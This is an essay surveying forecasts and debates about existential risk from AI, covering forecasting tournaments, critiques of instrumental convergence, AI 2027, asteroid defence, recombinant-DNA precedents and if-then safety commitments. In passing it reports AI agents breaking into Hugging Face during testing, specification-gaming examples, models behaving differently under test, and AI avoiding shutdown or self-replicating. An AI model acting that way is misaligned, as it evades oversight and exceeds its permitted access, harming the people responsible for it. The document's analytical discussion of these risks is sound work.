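The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its participants were 80 experts on threats to humanity, including 32 AI experts, and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They forecast first alone and then in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for explanations that persuaded others. Predictions about 2100 cannot be checked for decades, so on distant questions the organisers rewarded people for correctly guessing what other participants would predict.

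Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, gives the medians in this table. The last two rows come from a later survey that only some participants answered.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| By 2100, AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
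| Human extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The experts' estimate is about eight times the superforecasters' in the second row, but little more than twice as high in the last row. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive and how soon disaster would follow, although the later survey defined extinction less precisely. The teams also disagreed about whether an AI could kill everyone. Doubters pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that an AI might act first to avoid being switched off, and would need to succeed only once.

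The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easy to do when nobody will check the forecast for decades. It also notes that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The difference between their near and distant forecasts need not be a sign of bias, since anyone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it is far more capable would forecast the same way. Some participants later blamed fatigue for the lack of persuasion. They had already been working for months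 when the two groups met, and they argued in written comments instead of talking.

The medians are also less reliable than they look. The experts may not represent their fields, since about 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and around half of the experts dropped out. When the organisers asked the public about extinction, requesting odds instead of percentages lowered the answers about a millionfold. Practised forecasters are probably harder to sway, but the tournament didn't test them this way.

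The two groups were much closer on what to do. Hadshar reports that when participants divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. After the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only when they divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing spending. They thought AI had less than a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity but still wanted the next dollar spent on reducing that risk, perhaps because they thought it was underfunded.

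### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the same organisers ran a smaller, more intensive project, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024). The project brought together 11 people sceptical of an AI catastrophe, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about one for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists suggested the concerned participants.

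The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. However, many participants who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the discussion.

The sceptics finished working through the arguments, so Philip Trammell's worry about who finishes an argument doesn't apply well here. They spent a median of 80 hours on the work, against 31 for the concerned group, and the organisers judged that each side could summarise the other's case well. However, a commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary omitted the concerned group's opening point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Ignorance of the arguments may matter more in the wider field. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited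 exposure to the main ideas in AI safety.

The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100, with the sceptics putting the chance at 90 per cent and the concerned group at 88. They were also fairly close on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within a thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30 per cent and the concerned group at 40.

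The two groups disagreed widely about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected a longer wait before AI far surpassed people in everything. They also thought AI systems were less likely to acquire goals that lead to extinction, doubted that even a very advanced AI could easily kill everyone, and had more faith in society's response.

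These disagreements rested on different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps, which sceptics thought a poor way to predict the future. One reader suggested that this difference follows from the positions themselves, because a sceptic can point to the past, while anyone who expects a break with it has to explain why. That may be true, but it doesn't make long arguments more reliable.

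The organisers also searched for cruxes, questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would shift people's estimates the most. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics cared much more about demonstrations of this kind than about theory. But the organisers expected one of the best cruxes to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a demonstration, but the METR question was not about hacking.

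### Who was right about progress?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* compares the forecasts with the results. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to what AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
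|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. By Bayes' rule, the Olympiad result alone favours the experts' view over the superforecasters' by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly four to one.

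The experts did worse on climate technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts also expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than superforecasters did, and it cost more than either group predicted. It looks as if the experts expected technology in general to advance faster, which made them more accurate on one subject and less accurate on another. Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both were less accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

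Nobody can yet measure whether people who are right about progress are also right about catastrophe, so the researchers looked for a link between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate. The accuracy score combined questions about AI with questions about bioweapons and hydrogen prices, so it could have hidden a weak link between accuracy on AI questions and estimates of risk. But a near-zero result is not surprising after the 2023 collaboration, where people who agreed that powerful AI was coming still disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred about how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Predicting extinction requires a view about what goals such systems would have and how people would respond, as well as the feel for trends needed to predict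 a test score.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys its members every month. According to the institute, the panel includes 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, as well as AI scientists and people from industry.

Early results from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave little support to the expectation that superintelligence is imminent. The great majority of forecasts fell far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies. However, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes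 equations, the subject of one of these problems. If mathematicians confirm that the result settles the problem, the panel's forecast will look very cautious.

In a later round of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert forecast 14 per cent for 2026 on a measure of hard coding tasks. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) also concludes from recent results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. METR's measurements show that some abilities have grown quickly. In its January 2026 figures, GPT-5, released the previous August, could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours. For a model METR tested in March 2026, the equivalent task length was at least 16 hours, beyond which METR considers measurements with its present tasks unreliable.

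Forecasters do not always guess low, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast was about right on two tests, including one of very hard mathematics, and fairly close on two more. On a test of cybersecurity skills, the median was 20 percentage points too low. Some of those who got this wrong had reasoned that the test was hard without checking how fast scores were rising.

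By June 2026, the panel's median forecast was an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Their definition is demanding, since the AI would have to do better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters were the more sceptical group in 2022 but now give the earlier date, though three years is a small difference in forecasts this uncertain.

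The wording of such questions matters. Early reports on the panel said experts gave very rapid progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance. A discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* led to a correction, because panellists had been predicting what share of the panel would choose that description, not how likely it was. The two can differ because panellists who all think slow progress is 70 per cent likely may each expect nearly everyone to choose it.

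Panellists also predicted when AI would match the best human forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that, for the ForecastBench benchmark, the median prediction was 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which makes the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several models had probably drawn level already. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this because the comparison uses superforecasters' results from 2024, and because Good Judgment has not found AI to be their equal in its work for clients. Good Judgment has a stake in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection to the old human results is fair.

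### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who distrust probabilities of extinction, have also set out what they expect to happen in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that AI may transform the economy, but call it "normal" because they think the transformation will take decades and people can keep control of AI as they have of other tools.

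In their main argument, they separate three things that critics and enthusiasts tend to treat as one. Researchers invent methods, such as language models; companies turn the methods into products; and people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. Benchmarks measure progress in methods, and a leap in methods does not lead directly to a leap in products or adoption. Factory owners had electric power for decades before they gained much from it, because they first had to redesign the whole factory around it and hire and train people differently.

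AI takes longer to put into use where mistakes are dangerous. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it had partly been predicting sepsis from the treatment. The program AlphaZero could teach itself chess in hours because losing a game harms nobody, but self-driving cars have needed more than two decades of cautious trials on roads.

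Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. More recent figures still show a gap between use and results. McKinsey's August 2026 survey, "The state of AI in 2026", found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. MIT Sloan described research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. AI therefore does not seem to be transforming the economy as fast as its test scores are rising.

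Slow adoption is good evidence about jobs and growth but weaker evidence about catastrophe, because slow adoption by hospitals doesn't protect anyone from a system that escapes during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, not development. The Hugging Face break-in counts against that, because OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they carried it out. Their essay also presents its future as the median outcome and attaches no probabilities to it. Someone could accept that future as the most likely one and still want precautions against a worse one. Narayanan and Kapoor would object only to drastic precautions, because they think policies designed to control superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be normal.

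### Would a capable AI want power?

The concerned side needs some reason to expect AI systems to turn on people, and the usual one is instrumental convergence. This is the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so that agents with very different goals will all tend to seek it. Joe Carlsmith's premises about power-seeking rely on it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that its defenders have shown something much weaker than they need. He distinguishes three claims:

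- **Goal realisation:** power would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of agents would be likely to seek power.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to seek so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad accepts that power is useful, but says the other claims don't follow. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To get from the first claim to the third, someone has to show that AI systems will care so little about people that taking over the world seems an acceptable way to reach their goals.

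The standard answer is that developers will build such systems by accident, because training gives AI goals that nobody intended. In one real case, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But Thorstad points out that a goal can be slightly wrong without being lethal. An AI that valued tea-drinking a little too highly would be misaligned, meaning it had goals its makers would not want, but it would not be a cause for worry.

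Thorstad also thinks the examples come from very simple systems. Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer quickly, gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused and explained why. A system trained on most of what people have written is unlikely to misunderstand an instruction so badly.

The reply seems right about misunderstanding, but it is weaker evidence about how AI will behave, because a system can describe the right conduct in conversation and then act differently when it is working towards a score. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong. The third claim may also be stronger than the worried side needs, since one badly misaligned system in wide use might be enough, even if most possible systems were harmless. Few people want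 to rule the world, as Thorstad says, but a few have tried, and companies may run thousands of copies of a single model.

Thorstad also considers mathematical theorems, particularly those of Alexander Turner and colleagues, who aimed to prove that most goals favour keeping options open. He argues that these don't establish the third claim either. He concludes that the leading arguments fail, which doesn't mean that the danger is unreal. Someone who finds him convincing should lower her estimate of the danger if her fear rested mainly on instrumental convergence, but she has less reason to if she worries because AI agents have already attacked real computers.

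### AI 2027

The best-known forecast on the other side is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company month by month. The company uses AI to write code and then to do research, so each generation of models helps build the next one faster. By the end of 2027 it has superintelligence. In the darker of the two endings, the company races against China, loses control of its AI, and everybody dies.

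AI 2027 is so detailed that it is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Its authors didn't claim that everything would happen on schedule, and several of them privately expected the main events later than 2027. But the detail made its predictions possible to grade, unlike those of most of the futurists in Dan Luu's sample. When two of its authors graded the predictions for 2025 early the next year, they found that measurable progress had been roughly 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

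If everything continued at 65 per cent of the planned speed, the scenario's 33 months would take about 51, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. This calculation leaves out the sharp acceleration that the scenario expects once AI does most of the research. The predictions checked so far are therefore the least controversial ones. Their results support the scenario's account of the recent trend, though at a slower pace, but they are very little evidence of whether the acceleration will happen.

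There are some signs of the mechanism. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that the use of AI coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February, although its own models made the ratings. The figures on software releases suggest that faster coding needn't mean proportionately faster research. The sceptics quoted by Rendall and colleagues add that even brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production.

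### Facts, standards of evidence and priorities

In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found little sign that the dispute over advanced AI is about values, although people often assume that a dispute this stubborn must be. They used several language models to extract the arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. Wherever two arguments clashed, they used the models to identify and classify the root disagreement.

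| Root of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Causes (how one thing leads to another) | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% |
| Values | 11.1% |

Most of the few remaining disagreements were about definitions. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are a typical pair. Both think extinction is unacceptable, but LeCun expects capable AI to arrive gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, while Yampolskiy doubts that anyone would get a second chance after a failure. Values seemed to matter more when the guests discussed AI companions, because they disagreed about what counts as a real relationship.

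Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the reasons they give may not be the ones that convinced them. The study also has no category for standards of evidence, which the 2023 collaboration suggests are important. Suppose two people disagree about whether training will produce dangerous goals. In the study's models, this would count as a disagreement about causes. But one of them may accept a chain of reasoning as good grounds for belief, while the other wants to see training produce such goals first. In that case, more facts of the usual kind won't settle the disagreement until there is a demonstration.

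Disagreements about priorities are a separate kind. In the tournament, people who gave very different probabilities wanted to fund the same work. Narayanan and Kapoor might agree with a worried researcher about the next few years of test results and still oppose her policies, because they think those policies would concentrate power and leave society less resilient. It helps to identify which kind of disagreement an argument involves, because new results can settle a dispute over the pace of progress, but two people who want different amounts of proof will interpret the same results differently.

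### What each side has had to revise

Sceptics have had to concede the most about what AI can do. Superforecasters put the chance of AI winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about one in forty, and expert panels were still underestimating AI in 2026. This summer's incidents have also made it harder to call harmful behaviour by AI purely theoretical. The sceptics' stronger claims have held up better, including that AI spreads slowly through the economy and that there is a gap between a useful tool and a system that seeks power.

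People who fear AI have had to revise at least their fastest timetables. They also can't claim that doubters would agree if they engaged with the arguments, since one group of doubters spent a median of 80 hours doing so and barely changed their views. The old picture of an AI that ruins the world by taking an order too literally fits today's language models poorly. When those models cause trouble, they seem to understand what people would want but pursue something else.

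Advanced AI itself is no longer a low-probability prospect. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who estimated a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They note that estimates have since moved earlier and that a few people maintain AGI is already here. Taken at face value, the panel's June 2026 figures imply about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80 per cent). Even the sceptics of 2023 thought very capable AI was nearly certain this century. Whether it will be transformative also depends on adoption, but Narayanan and Kapoor mostly dispute how quickly that will happen.

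People still dispute whether an AI catastrophe is unlikely. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent is low, although many of them called their own estimates worryingly high, while the concerned group's 20 per cent is not low for such an event. Progress in AI is only indirect evidence about the risk. Suppose a sceptic gave transformative AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving this century and a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. If impressive results persuade her to raise the first figure to 90 per cent, her probability of catastrophe rises from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent. To raise it much further, she would need evidence about how such systems behave and whether people can control them.

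## How can one act on an unlikely possibility without being taken in?

While people wait for better evidence about how advanced AI would behave, they can look at how others have handled unlikely dangers. Asteroid impacts are an encouraging example, because officials now rely on warnings from astronomers they used to laugh at.

### From jokes to telescopes

Chapman (1998), an astronomer who took part in this change, describes it in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*. A few scientists had written about the danger since the 1940s, but hardly anyone followed it up. Then in 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and their colleagues reported a thin layer of rock rich in iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids. The layer dated from when the dinosaurs died out, and they proposed that an asteroid about six miles wide had killed them. In 1991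 geologists identified a crater in Mexico as the impact site.

The Alvarez hypothesis showed what a large impact could do, but it did not make the present danger a respectable subject. When Chapman and his colleague David Morrison offered a paper on that danger to a 1988 conference about extinctions, the organisers at first rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort the discussion of the past. When Vice-President Dan Quayle expressed concern about impacts in a speech, columnists made fun of him. Astronomers called this "the giggle factor", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* (2000).

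In 1990 a congressional committee accepted that a large asteroid impact was extremely unlikely, but thought it "only prudent to assess the nature of the threat". It told NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to stop them. Morrison led the first study, the Spaceguard report of 1992, which proposed six telescopes costing $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. Over 25 years they would find 90 per cent of the asteroids wider than 1 kilometre that cross the Earth's orbit. Most likely, none would be heading for Earth. That finding would still reduce the danger to about a quarter of its previous level, mostly from comets and the asteroids the survey had missed.

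The report's chapter *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts* put the chance of an impact that might end civilisation at very roughly 1 in 10,000 during a lifetime, or about 1 in 30,000 over the 25 years of the survey. Suppose such an impact would kill a billion people, a government values each life at $1 million, and finding the asteroid early would let people prevent half of the harm. A $300 million survey would then be worth funding if the chance of an impact over those 25 years were above about 1 in 1.7 million. The estimated chance was more than fifty times that threshold, so the survey would have been worth funding even if the estimate were fifty times too high. Sagan and Ostro argued similarly in 1994 that refining the estimate was well worth doing because it was so cheap.

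The second study went badly. It brought in weapons scientists, including Edward Teller, who wanted to practise by deflecting a real asteroid with a bomb. Many of them had planned for small, frequent asteroids, which Chapman says burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. The organisers kept the press out, and journalists suspected that the weapons laboratories were looking for work after the Cold War. Some people also suspected the astronomers of wanting new telescopes. Carl Sagan worried that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. NASA spent less than $500,000 of new money on searching for asteroids in 1993.

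In July 1994, pieces of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth, visible through small telescopes. Chapman thinks this led the public to see an impact on Earth as a real possibility rather than a theoretical curiosity. It should have had little effect on anyone's estimate of the risk, because astronomers already knew that such impacts happen and that Jupiter is hit at least a thousand times as often as the Earth. But Congress asked for a new search plan before the week ended.

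NASA delivered the plan in 1995 and recommended against paying for it. By 1998 it had adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of the asteroids wider than 1 kilometre within ten years, but in 2000 it was spending only about $2 million a year. Morrison (2004) reported that astronomers had found more than half of them. They reached 90 per cent around 2010 and have since passed 95 per cent. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of asteroids wider than 140 metres by 2020. Twenty years after that instruction, astronomers had found a little under half.

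NASA eventually tested a deflection without a bomb. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft, on a mission that cost about $325 million, hit Dimorphos, a small moon of another asteroid. The collision shortened the moon's orbital period of 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 33 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success. The test posed no danger to the Earth, which partly addresses Sagan's worry, but it involved only one object, about 160 metres wide. A larger asteroid, or one that astronomers found only a few months before impact, would be much harder to deflect.

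### The asteroid that might have hit in 2032

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile found an asteroid that had passed the Earth two days earlier. Astronomers named it 2024 YR4 and later measured it at about 60 metres wide, big enough to devastate a city. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, records what people did as the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 rose and fell.

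| Date | Chance of impact | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late December | about 0.05% | Observatories made routine follow-up observations, and three centres compared their calculations. |
| 21–22 January | 0.5 to 1% | NASA's planetary defence office warned its own managers, and astronomers used larger telescopes. |
| 27–29 January | 1 to 1.3% | NASA notified other US agencies, and an international network notified the United Nations. |
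| Early February | up to 1.9% | Space agencies decided it was too soon to recommend a mission. |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Astronomers kept observing. |
| 24 February | 0.004% | NASA and the network announced that the danger was over. |

The chance rose because astronomers were learning more about where the asteroid would be. At first they knew only that it would be somewhere in a long strip of space. Suppose the strip is 1 million kilometres long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere in it. If the Earth, which is nearly 13,000 kilometres wide, lies inside the strip, the chance of a collision is about 1.3 per cent. If new observations shorten the strip to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.1 per cent. Once the shortened strip no longer includes the Earth, the chance falls to almost nothing.

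If the figures are sound, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach a 3 per cent chance of impact will miss, so this miss does not show that the warning was a mistake. The astronomers had also expected the rise. In mid-January Davide Farnocchia, who calculates orbits for NASA, gave a 70 per cent chance that the probability of impact would pass 1 per cent, so the officials he told had no reason to think the rise meant the situation was getting out of control. Astronomers had handled an earlier case worse. In March 1998 they announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit in 2028, and had to correct themselves a day later.

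The space agencies had agreed in advance what to do if an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth reached 1 per cent. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) would notify governments, and a separate group would start planning a space mission if the asteroid was wider than 50 metres and due within 50 years. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) was its first such notice outside an exercise. 2024 YR4 also met the conditions for mission planning, but the planning group treated the threshold as guidance and held back, saying it would look again by early May, when the asteroid would fade from view. With nearly eight years left, waiting three months would do little harm and would probably make the planning unnecessary. The decision would have been harder in May if the chance had still been 3 per cent, because astronomers could not have seen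 the asteroid again until 2028.

IAWN (2025) closed the case on 24 February, six days after the estimated risk peaked. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) still estimated a 1.7 per cent chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon. IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026) reports that James Webb Space Telescope observations a year later reduced that chance to zero.

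### Why most dangers are harder

Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit by counting craters on the Moon and asteroids in the sky, but there are no past catastrophes caused by superintelligent machines to count. Observing asteroids is also cheap, since some of the 63 or more observatories that contributed to the work on the asteroid 2024 YR4, such as the Webb telescope, already existed for other purposes. Watching an asteroid doesn't change how it behaves, whereas AI models sometimes behave differently when people test them.

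Nobody makes money from asteroids that might hit the Earth, either, so nobody had a reason to hide the observations or deny the danger. AI companies, by contrast, earn their income from the technology that may be dangerous, and they hold much of the evidence about it. People did sometimes benefit from the fear of asteroids. Besides the weapons scientists, Chapman mentions Chinese officials who in 1996 opposed a ban on nuclear tests because bombs might be useful against asteroids.

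### The biologists who stopped work

Recombinant DNA was closer to AI in these respects, because the people who raised the alarm also wanted to use the technique. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in some laboratory animals, and colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain kinds of experiment, and, as far as anyone knows, they did.

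About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the paused experiments. They matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The riskier ones needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and the scientists agreed not to do a few at all. The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into official guidelines in 1976. Its researchers then tested one of the fears by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The DNA proved far less infectious than the virus. The agency relaxed the rules in stages from 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

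Berg continued to think the pause was prudent. It lasted about seven months, covered only some experiments, and helped persuade the public that scientists could be trusted to regulate themselves. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon decided that the alarm had been exaggerated. He thought scientists had frightened the public about a danger they had no evidence for, and had burdened useful research with rules for years.

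The later experiments support Watson about the size of the danger, but nobody had done them in 1974. A short pause to find out whether a new organism could spread cancer was reasonable. The rules that followed are harder to defend because they lasted much longer, although they allowed most research to continue and the institutes loosened them as evidence came in. The scientists also left deliberate misuse, such as biological weapons, out of the meeting, so the good safety record since then is weak evidence that they chose the right dangers to discuss.

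### Four methods and the evidence for them

Both cases began with modest investigation, which is worthwhile even at probabilities far too low to justify drastic action. With 2024 YR4, a few weeks of telescope time made a space mission unnecessary. The method works less well if the only informative experiment is dangerous. The biologists avoided this problem by testing a mouse virus in a secure laboratory before anyone did the riskier experiments.

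Another method is to prefer measures that would be useful in several futures. Suppose an AI company could keep detailed records of everything done with its most powerful systems. The records would cost 1.5 and would save 10 if outsiders attacked the company, if a member of staff misused a system, or if a system itself did something harmful. If each of these has a 10 per cent chance, the expected saving from each is only 1, which doesn't justify the cost, but the expected saving from all three is 3. A sceptic who thinks the danger from the systems themselves is imaginary still expects to save 2, so she should pay for the records too.

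Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a plan for records of this kind. The company would search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. The telescopes that tracked 2024 YR4 are better evidence for the method, since some of them would have been worth building even if no asteroid had ever threatened the Earth. But some measures help in only one future. A spacecraft for deflecting asteroids is useful only if an asteroid is coming, and in that case no general-purpose measure will replace it.

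People can also write down in advance what would change their minds, which makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. Medical trials offer some evidence that this works. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials showed a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of 25 after 2000, when researchers had to register in advance what they would measure. Other things changed over the same period, but the drop suggests that many of the earlier researchers had chosen their measure of success after seeing the data.

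Advance statements work better if somebody else checks the result. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that researchers should treat a claim that an AI system is safe as a guess that has to survive serious attempts to refute it. None of the ten AI safety papers he examined cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is small, so the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as about 28 per cent, and he coded the papers alone.

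Scoring forecasts applies the same discipline to probabilities. The Brier score, a common method, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the asteroid 2024 YR4 misses, someone who gave it a 3 per cent chance of hitting gets a penalty of 0.0009, and someone who gave it 50 per cent gets 0.25. One score could be luck, but a few hundred show whether a forecaster exaggerates. In tournaments funded by an American intelligence agency from 2011 to 2015, about an hour of training in probability improved people's scores by 6 to 11 per cent. Scores can expose a person who predicts disaster every year, but they help less with a disaster that can happen only once.

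### Promises to act if a danger appears

Several AI developers have made if-then commitments. These guard against drift, where each new ability seems only slightly more dangerous than the last, so nobody ever finds the right moment to stop. They also guard against panic, because people choose the response while calm and can point to the threshold when others demand something more extreme.

The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain levels of ability, such as enough to help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not provide the safeguards in time.

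In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Anthropic (2026) explained that some of the plan had worked. The policy had pushed the company to build filters against biological and chemical weapons, which it introduced in May 2025, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months of the first version. But the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and no company could meet some of the later requirements alone.

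Thresholds are difficult to use partly because tests are imprecise. Suppose a company promises to act when a model's true ability reaches 100, and its tests have a typical error of 20 points either way. A model that scores 95 then has about a 40 per cent chance of being over the threshold already. The company could instead promise to act at a score of 67, where that chance is only about 5 per cent. It would often act too early, but nobody would have to argue about whether the promise applied. Anthropic says that it did add safeguards in doubtful cases, but complained that doubtful results did not persuade anyone else.

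The company also argues that if one careful developer stops while the rest continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. In terms of the action threshold, a company that pauses alone bears the whole burden but removes only a small share of the risk, whereas a joint pause would remove much more. The July 2026 version of the policy therefore includes some commitments that apply only if Anthropic can be confident that other developers are doing the same.

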